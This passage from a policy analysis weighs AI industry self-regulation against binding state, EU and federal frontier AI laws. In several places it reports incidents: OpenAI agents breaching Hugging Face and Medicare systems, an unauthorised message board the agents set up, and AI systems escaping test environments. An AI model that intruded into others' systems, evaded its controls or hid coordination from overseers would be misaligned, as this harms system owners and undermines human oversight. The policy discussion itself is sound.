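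The US Department of Labor, in a review with the same title, rated the causal evidence as only moderate. The researchers didn't have the list from which California drew the names, so they had to find comparable firms themselves instead of using those that weren't drawn.

The same team later ran a better test on federal inspections, using the full lottery. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes the results for 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. Workplaces selected for inspection had 3 percent fewer serious injuries over four years, a result that narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The true effect of an inspection is probably somewhat larger, because inspectors never reached a fifth of the workplaces selected and visited about a quarter of those not selected within three years. The study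 again found no significant effect on business. An inspection cost the government about $3,400 and prevented 0.8 serious injuries on average, so preventing one serious injury cost about $4,250, not counting what employers spent to comply.

So the later and stronger study suggests that inspections have a smaller benefit than the well-known study found, though still at low cost. Both studies compare inspected and uninspected workplaces under the same law, so they measure the effect of inspections but can't show the effect of the law itself. Levine (2012) told Congress that inspections save employers billions of dollars a year. If he is right, many firms had been neglecting precautions that would have paid for themselves, which is a problem for the view that self-interest is enough.

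### When self-regulation works

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who earlier co-wrote the first study of Responsible Care, says effective schemes share outside pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum for changing the rules. The nuclear and chemical cases suggest further conditions, and frontier AI meets only some of these conditions.

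| Condition | Nuclear operators | Chemical firms before 2002 | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Visible conduct | To INPO and the NRC | Emissions, but not management | Very little |
| Common reputation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sanctions | Peers, insurer and regulator | Almost none | None in the accord |
| Credible threat of law | Constant | Some | Growing but uncertain |
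| Little competition between members | Yes | No | No |

The small number of AI developers is an advantage for self-regulation. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses two ways a scheme can go wrong when outsiders can't see what members do: bad performers join to look respectable, and members stop trying once they are in. With only six signatories to the White House accord, each can watch the others fairly closely. But Amazon and Microsoft haven't signed, and no American scheme can expel a Chinese developer.

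A bigger problem is that outsiders can't easily see what AI companies do. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law already made chemical plants report their emissions to a register, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no equivalent register, so researchers who score AI companies depend mostly on what the companies choose to publish.

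Anthropic told its investors that AI companies share a reputation, but chemical firms shared one too, and the scheme they produced had no penalties. King and Lenox add that membership can help protect a firm in a lawsuit, because the firm can say it followed accepted practice. If courts came to treat the accord as the industry's standard of care, a signatory could use it as a defence even if its audits were weak.

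The November midterms made legislation a more credible threat. But a company may welcome legislation if it expects a weak federal law to override stricter state laws, so the threat gives developers a reason to follow a voluntary scheme only if the likely law is stricter than the scheme.

### Gavoor's case for self-regulation

In *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026), Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, makes the fullest recent argument for relying on industry bodies. Gavoor argues that self-regulation will be a main way of governing American AI in the near term because Congress is slow and divided, AI policy changes with each president, and the Supreme Court has made it easier for companies to challenge federal agencies.

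The strictest bodies Gavoor describes would write enforceable rules, conduct audits and punish offenders by withdrawing membership, certification or access to the market, sanctions that Responsible Care lacked. The federal government could support these bodies by tying its own purchases to their standards, and Congress could later write those standards into law and override conflicting state rules.

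Gavoor expects self-regulation because Congress and the agencies are weak, but that is also a reason to doubt it would work, since INPO succeeded with a powerful regulator, the NRC, behind it. Government purchasing rules would put some pressure on AI developers, but a developer with enough private customers could do without government contracts. Gavoor also writes, in a passage quoted by City Journal, that when an industry regulates itself effectively, "the threat of external regulation correspondingly diminishes". He means this as an incentive for companies to take part, but if the threat is what makes them comply, a scheme that looks successful may remove the pressure it depends on. fathomai's *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* warns that self-regulation can weaken political demand for binding rules and create only the appearance of accountability. INPO avoided this because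 the NRC remained in place.

Any such body also needs rivals to cooperate. City Journal, which endorses Gavoor's plan, calls this both the key to self-regulation and the biggest obstacle to it, since the AI industry is "wired for competition, not collaboration". Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, likewise blames competition for holding back safety, and cites Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge. Nuclear utilities mostly had local monopolies, so they could share safety knowledge without losing customers to each other. By contrast, an OpenAI engineer who inspected Anthropic's training methods would learn things worth billions.

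Frontier developers have begun to cooperate a little, on outside evaluators and regular meetings, but neither requires a company to give up a lead. Antitrust law may prevent stronger cooperation, and Gavoor identifies it as the main limit on private governance. Competitors that shut a rival out of the market for breaking their safety rules look much like a cartel, whatever their motives.

One way around this is to give the body legal authority, as Congress did in finance. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The Cato Institute describes how FINRA and its predecessors inspected firms and could expel them, while the Securities and Exchange Commission reviewed their rules and kept control of important decisions. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) lists Google, Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott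 Bessent among those who want something similar for AI. The administration was considering an independent regulator like this in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), but the accord it announced in September did not include one.

FINRA is a poor example of self-regulation, however, because the law requires most brokers to belong to it and a public agency supervises it. An AI version would be a form of binding oversight that used private experts. Drawing on the history of finance, Steele (2026) argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* that such bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

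### Where the comparisons break down

Researchers could judge safety schemes in chemical plants and workplaces because accidents happened often enough to count; Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had data on 304. No AI disaster on the scale that the new laws describe has happened, so a scheme that halved the danger would produce the same record as one that did nothing. INPO partly solved this problem by tracking smaller failures, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Counting AI systems' escapes from test environments might serve the same purpose, but nobody has shown that fewer escapes would mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

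AI also differs from nuclear power as a technology. Reactors stay in place and change slowly, and INPO's inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like. By contrast, thieves can copy AI models, and developers replace their models every few months, often before anyone has worked out how to test the last one properly. Peer inspectors could usefully tell a laboratory that its methods were worse than its rivals', but they couldn't tell it whether those methods were good enough.

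Workplace inspections are a better precedent for simple AI precautions. An inspector doesn't need a theory of machine intelligence to check whether a supposedly offline test environment is connected to the internet. That check could have caught the fault behind Anthropic's first three reported breaches.

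## What binding AI rules require, cost and have changed

California, New York and Illinois require frontier AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety rules. No state law on frontier AI requires an inspector to check that an offline test is really offline. The European Union's AI Act goes further, but like the state laws, it doesn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model.

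### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026 and became the model for the other two states. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework on ten subjects, including how they test for dangerous capabilities, protect unreleased models from theft and respond to incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Smaller frontier developers have lighter duties, and only the largest can be fined under the law.

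| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Same | Same | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
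| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on each new model | Same, plus file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model; reduce its risks; keep it secure |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
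| Power to stop a model on safety grounds | None | None | None | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |

New York comes closest of any state to licensing frontier AI developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which amended the RAISE Act, bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement covers only details such as the company's addresses, owners and contacts, and the law gives officials no power to reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

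The European Commission's *Article 93* sets out the only real power in the table to stop a model. The Commission makes a "request", but it can fine a provider that refuses. A developer still doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

The state penalties are tiny for the companies they cover. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The EU's 3 percent fine would be roughly $2 billion for a company with Anthropic's current revenue. The bad publicity from a state fine, and the evidence it gave to people suing the company, would probably hurt more than the fine itself.

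Legislators weakened both earlier state laws before they took effect. According to the California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, she complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Three months later she signed amendments that brought the act into line with California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

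Illinois then went further than either state. Its law adds independent verification to rules that had relied on developers' self-reporting, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. The bill passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, although the developer may stop it from taking notes or copying documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, which the White House accord doesn't require.

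However, the audit only checks whether a developer has complied with the law, which mostly means following a framework that the developer wrote. An auditor could therefore approve a company that followed a weak framework. The audit should still catch a company that ignores its own framework, provided there are enough competent auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence.

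### What the laws have changed so far

Companies' published frameworks are weak evidence that California's SB 53 works, because the leading developers already had them. The Legislature acknowledged these existing frameworks in the law, but found that not every developer was reporting consistently enough. The main change under SB 53 is that the attorney general can now seek a fine when a company breaks its framework.

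Anthropic's response to SB 53 shows the limits of this approach. In December 2025 the company published a separate framework for complying with the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it dropped its pause pledge, which was in the voluntary policy. Even if the pledge had been in the compliance framework, SB 53 would have required Anthropic only to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

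An early dispute over SB 53 was about what OpenAI's own framework required. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards the framework required. OpenAI treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, but said the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

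The public can't yet tell how many incidents companies have reported to California. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first annual summary, with anonymised totals, isn't due until January 2027. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. A fine would be more visible, because the attorney general has to seek it in court. So far, companies have written most of the public information under SB 53 about themselves.

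It is doubtful that SB 53 required companies to report most of the 2026 breaches. The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

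OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Medicare, but caused no known deaths or injuries and nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The breaches could therefore qualify as incidents under SB 53 only if they involved deception. California could argue that the agents' unauthorised message board in the Hugging Face case qualified, although it would have to prove both deception and a higher catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach is harder to fit into the definition. When an incident does qualify, SB 53 requires the developer to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, but not to the victim.

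California had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that cause harm. New York and Illinois then copied California's definitions, so their 72-hour deadline wouldn't have required OpenAI to tell Medicare sooner either. To cover the breaches, a law would need to define an incident by what the model did, such as entering someone else's computer system, and require the developer to notify that system's owner.

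According to the European Commission, providers of models with systemic risk in Europe must report serious incidents and assess and reduce the risks. Under *Article 91*, Commission officials can demand documents and information from developers. The Commission gained its full enforcement powers only in August 2026, and four months is very little time to investigate a developer and decide on a penalty.

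The clearest effect of the EU's AI Act so far came before enforcement began. In 2025 most leading American developers signed the EU's code of practice, which offers a simple way to show compliance with the Act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Unlike companies that stayed out of the White House accord, Meta still has to meet the Act's legal duties.

It will be hard to measure how much any of these laws improves safety. Every leading American developer operates in California, so there is no similar group outside the law to compare them with. The $500 million revenue threshold might allow a comparison between developers just above and just below it, but there are too few developers near the threshold to learn much from.

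### What the rules cost

The largest cost figure in the American debate comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. In November 2025 its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity.

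The federal government collects about 17 cents in tax for every dollar of national output, so an extra $561 billion in revenue implies roughly $3.3 trillion in extra output, or nearly 1 percent of what the country is likely to produce over the decade. State laws might conceivably cost that much if they discouraged businesses throughout the economy from using AI, but it isn't believable that making a handful of developers publish safety plans would cost so much.

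CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. At most two of those were frontier safety laws. The $600 billion figure is therefore weak evidence of what SB 53 or the RAISE Act costs, even if it is accurate for state AI laws as a whole.

Official estimates for the EU's AI Act are much smaller but concern a different kind of rule. In 2021 the Commission expected compliance to cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a "high-risk" system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. These estimates were for products such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission made them before it added duties for general-purpose models, so they exclude the cost of those duties.

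The main costs of the state laws are staff and audits. A developer that employed 50 people on compliance at $500,000 each and paid $10 million for its annual audit would spend $35 million a year. That is 7 percent of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but about 0.05 percent for Anthropic at its third-quarter pace. The staffing and audit figures are hypothetical and probably too high, because Latham & Watkins expect companies that already comply in California and New York to need only modest changes for most of the Illinois law. But compliance can still be a trivial expense for the leading companies and a significant one for a smaller competitor.

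Critics of AI regulation often cite the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the apps to leave and launches of new apps fell by half. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found that venture capital investment in European technology firms fell relative to investment in American ones after the law took effect.

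These are serious costs, and the app study suggests that many useful products never appeared. But the GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles personal data, including a solo developer whose app earns nothing, while the state AI laws impose their full duties only on companies with revenue above $500 million. The GDPR studies are therefore much better evidence about broad AI laws that cover thousands of small businesses than about these state laws.

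*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Philippe Aghion, Antonin Bergeaud and John Van Reenen (2023), offers a closer comparison because it studies rules that start at a threshold. In France, many labour regulations apply once a firm has 50 employees. Firms just below that size innovated less, since growth would have brought them under the rules. The paper estimates that the regulations reduced innovation across the economy by about 5 percent, about as much as a 2.5 percent tax on profits would. The loss was mostly in small improvements rather than major breakthroughs.

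An AI developer with revenue of $490 million might face a similar incentive to stay small. It seems unlikely to act on it, because successful AI companies have been multiplying their revenue, and a developer would lose far more by not growing than it would save by avoiding a safety report. The French firms had to follow permanent labour rules that affected how they hired and managed people, while SB 53 mostly requires documents. A licensing law that delayed every new model could have much larger effects. The French study measures only the regulations' costs, not their benefits to workers.

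In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025) argues that well-designed regulation speeds up innovation. He cites a US government pilot in which 67 percent of participants said that a framework for managing AI risk had streamlined their work. He also cites a study in which financial technology firms that tested products under a regulator's supervision raised 15 percent more money. Neither is good evidence for binding rules, because the risk framework was voluntary and such supervised testing usually gives companies some relief from the normal rules.

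Abiri's better argument about competition with China is that a lead gained by abandoning safety rules wouldn't last, because the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. A defender of deregulation could reply that when the gap is only 2 percent, even a short delay could lose the lead. That is a strong objection to a rule that delays releases by months, but a weak one to a rule that requires a company to publish a report on release day.

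### Small companies and open models

The state laws mostly do not cover small companies. A start-up that adapts another company's frontier model appears not to count as a frontier developer in California, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, more than 10^26 operations. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

The laws could still affect small companies indirectly. Developers could use contracts to pass some of their compliance work on to customers. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, advises businesses that use frontier models to review their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting obligations. More companies may also cross the compute threshold as computing power gets cheaper, although the revenue threshold would still exempt the smaller ones from most duties.

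Open models raise a more difficult problem because their developers can't monitor every use or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. A developer worried about penalties for what others do with its model might stop publishing its weights. The law imposes no direct duties on small companies and researchers that build on open models, but they would then lose access to new ones.

The current state laws give developers little reason to react this way. They don't ban open releases, and publishing a framework costs about as much for an open model as for a closed one. In California, the reporting period for an incident starts only when the developer discovers it, so the developer doesn't have to track every copy. The EU exempts open models from some documentation duties but not from the duties for systemic risk. A power to block releases would matter much more, because a regulator can do little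 about an open model once it is published.

### The bills before Congress

As of December 2026, Congress hasn't passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI safety. The House proposal closest to the state laws began in June as a discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for violations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

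Obernolte and Trahan introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. The bill would have provided for audits, incident reports and emergency orders, and barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.

On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan published a summary of a new version that would leave stricter state laws in force. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may advance this version without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. She hasn't released the full text, so companies can't yet tell which state duties would still apply.

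The draft Senate bill would give the government more power, including the power to block the release of some models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a *duty of care*, which would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Companies could challenge a decision to block a model in federal court. In exchange, the bill would override state AI laws. The senators hadn't published a text by mid-September and were still negotiating how much power the government would have and who would test the models.

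A power to block releases would go well beyond the state laws, but it wouldn't have to require approval before each release, as a licence would. If developers could release a model unless officials objected, a short-staffed agency would let more models through than it would under a licence. The power's effect would also depend on whether a model stayed off the market while a court heard the developer's challenge.

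Other proposals are further from becoming law. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown when a system caused certain catastrophic incidents.

Even with their new majorities, Democrats can't pass any of this alone. With 56 Senate seats, they would need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic that usually takes 60 votes to end. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and up to 290 House members, and Democrats have about 259 in the House. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a December discussion in which none of the three speakers predicted a comprehensive law within a year.

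### Whether federal law should override the states

The dispute over preemption is mainly about whether a federal standard should be a floor or a ceiling for state laws. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York and Illinois could keep their 72-hour deadlines under a floor but would lose them under a ceiling. A moratorium would go further than a ceiling by blocking state laws without replacing them with a federal standard.

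The industry has tried all of these except a floor. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. But an executive order can't override a state law by itself, so the administration still needs Congress or the courts.

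CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said at the December discussion that the aim should be a consistent national approach, not preemption for its own sake. He warned that conflicting laws could drive smaller services out of some states. He gave the example of online safety, where some states require websites to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do so. Companies can't solve that problem by following the strictest law, because the requirements conflict.

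The three frontier safety laws have much less of this problem. They use the same thresholds and mostly the same duties, and a developer that reports within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. Lawyers still describe them differently. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the Illinois law an addition to an emerging "patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard. The second description fits the frontier laws better, though the first could still be right about state AI laws in general.

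All three laws also let state officials designate a federal standard that is at least as strict, which developers can then follow instead. California and New York allow this only for incident reports. Illinois would allow it for its whole law, but only if the federal standard included an equivalent audit requirement.

There is still a good case for a national law. A catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state border, and California's rules affect people in Ohio, who can't vote for California's legislators. The states have also given the work to agencies that specialize in other things: New York's new AI office is part of its financial regulator, and Illinois relies mainly on its emergency management agency. A well-staffed federal regulator could probably do better, but preempting state laws wouldn't by itself create one.

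Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill that the White House opposed, wants to leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but wants states to keep control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. He objects to a three-year ban on state action because "three years is a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, which would leave states with less reason to write their own.

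### Favouring regulation but opposing each bill

In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Peter Salib (2025) criticises people who agree that catastrophic AI risks need targeted laws but oppose each bill that is proposed. His main examples are Kevin Frazier, Alan Rozenshtein and Dean Ball. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, is generally sceptical of AI regulation himself.

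Frazier had four main objections to the original RAISE Act: its penalties could be too small for large companies and too large for small ones, the attorney general had limited resources, terms such as "appropriate" were ambiguous, and there might be too few auditors. Salib argues that these objections, while not exactly wrong, count against almost any law, since every law has some vague terms and every regulator has a limited budget. He thinks someone who rejects a reasonable bill should be able to describe a better one and have reason to think Congress will offer it.

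He also argued that preemption was premature. When he wrote, in June 2025, no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so a first law couldn't create a patchwork. Other states might copy it, and Congress could step in later if they didn't. He didn't expect a federal safety law soon.

Events have mostly supported these predictions. New York and Illinois copied much of California's law, and Congress still hasn't passed its own. But the two states also copied California's mistakes. All three now define a critical safety incident in a way that probably excludes most of the breaches of 2026. Salib gives too little weight to the danger that a flawed first law can become the template for the rest.

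The critics also seem to have been right about some details. New York's original bill required "appropriate" safeguards against "unreasonable" risks, as well as independent audits. The amended law dropped both requirements, which removed some of the ambiguity but also much of the protection. Illinois has since adopted an audit requirement, and Latham & Watkins expects the shortage of auditors that Frazier predicted. Illinois responded by giving companies until 2028 to prepare, which suggests that legislators can sometimes address a practical objection without abandoning the rule.

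Salib's argument now also applies to people who want much stricter regulation, because they may have to choose between a modest federal law and none. His advice to take what is available makes sense if the modest law lets states go further. But if it bars stricter state rules, accepting it could mean giving up Illinois's audits for something weaker.
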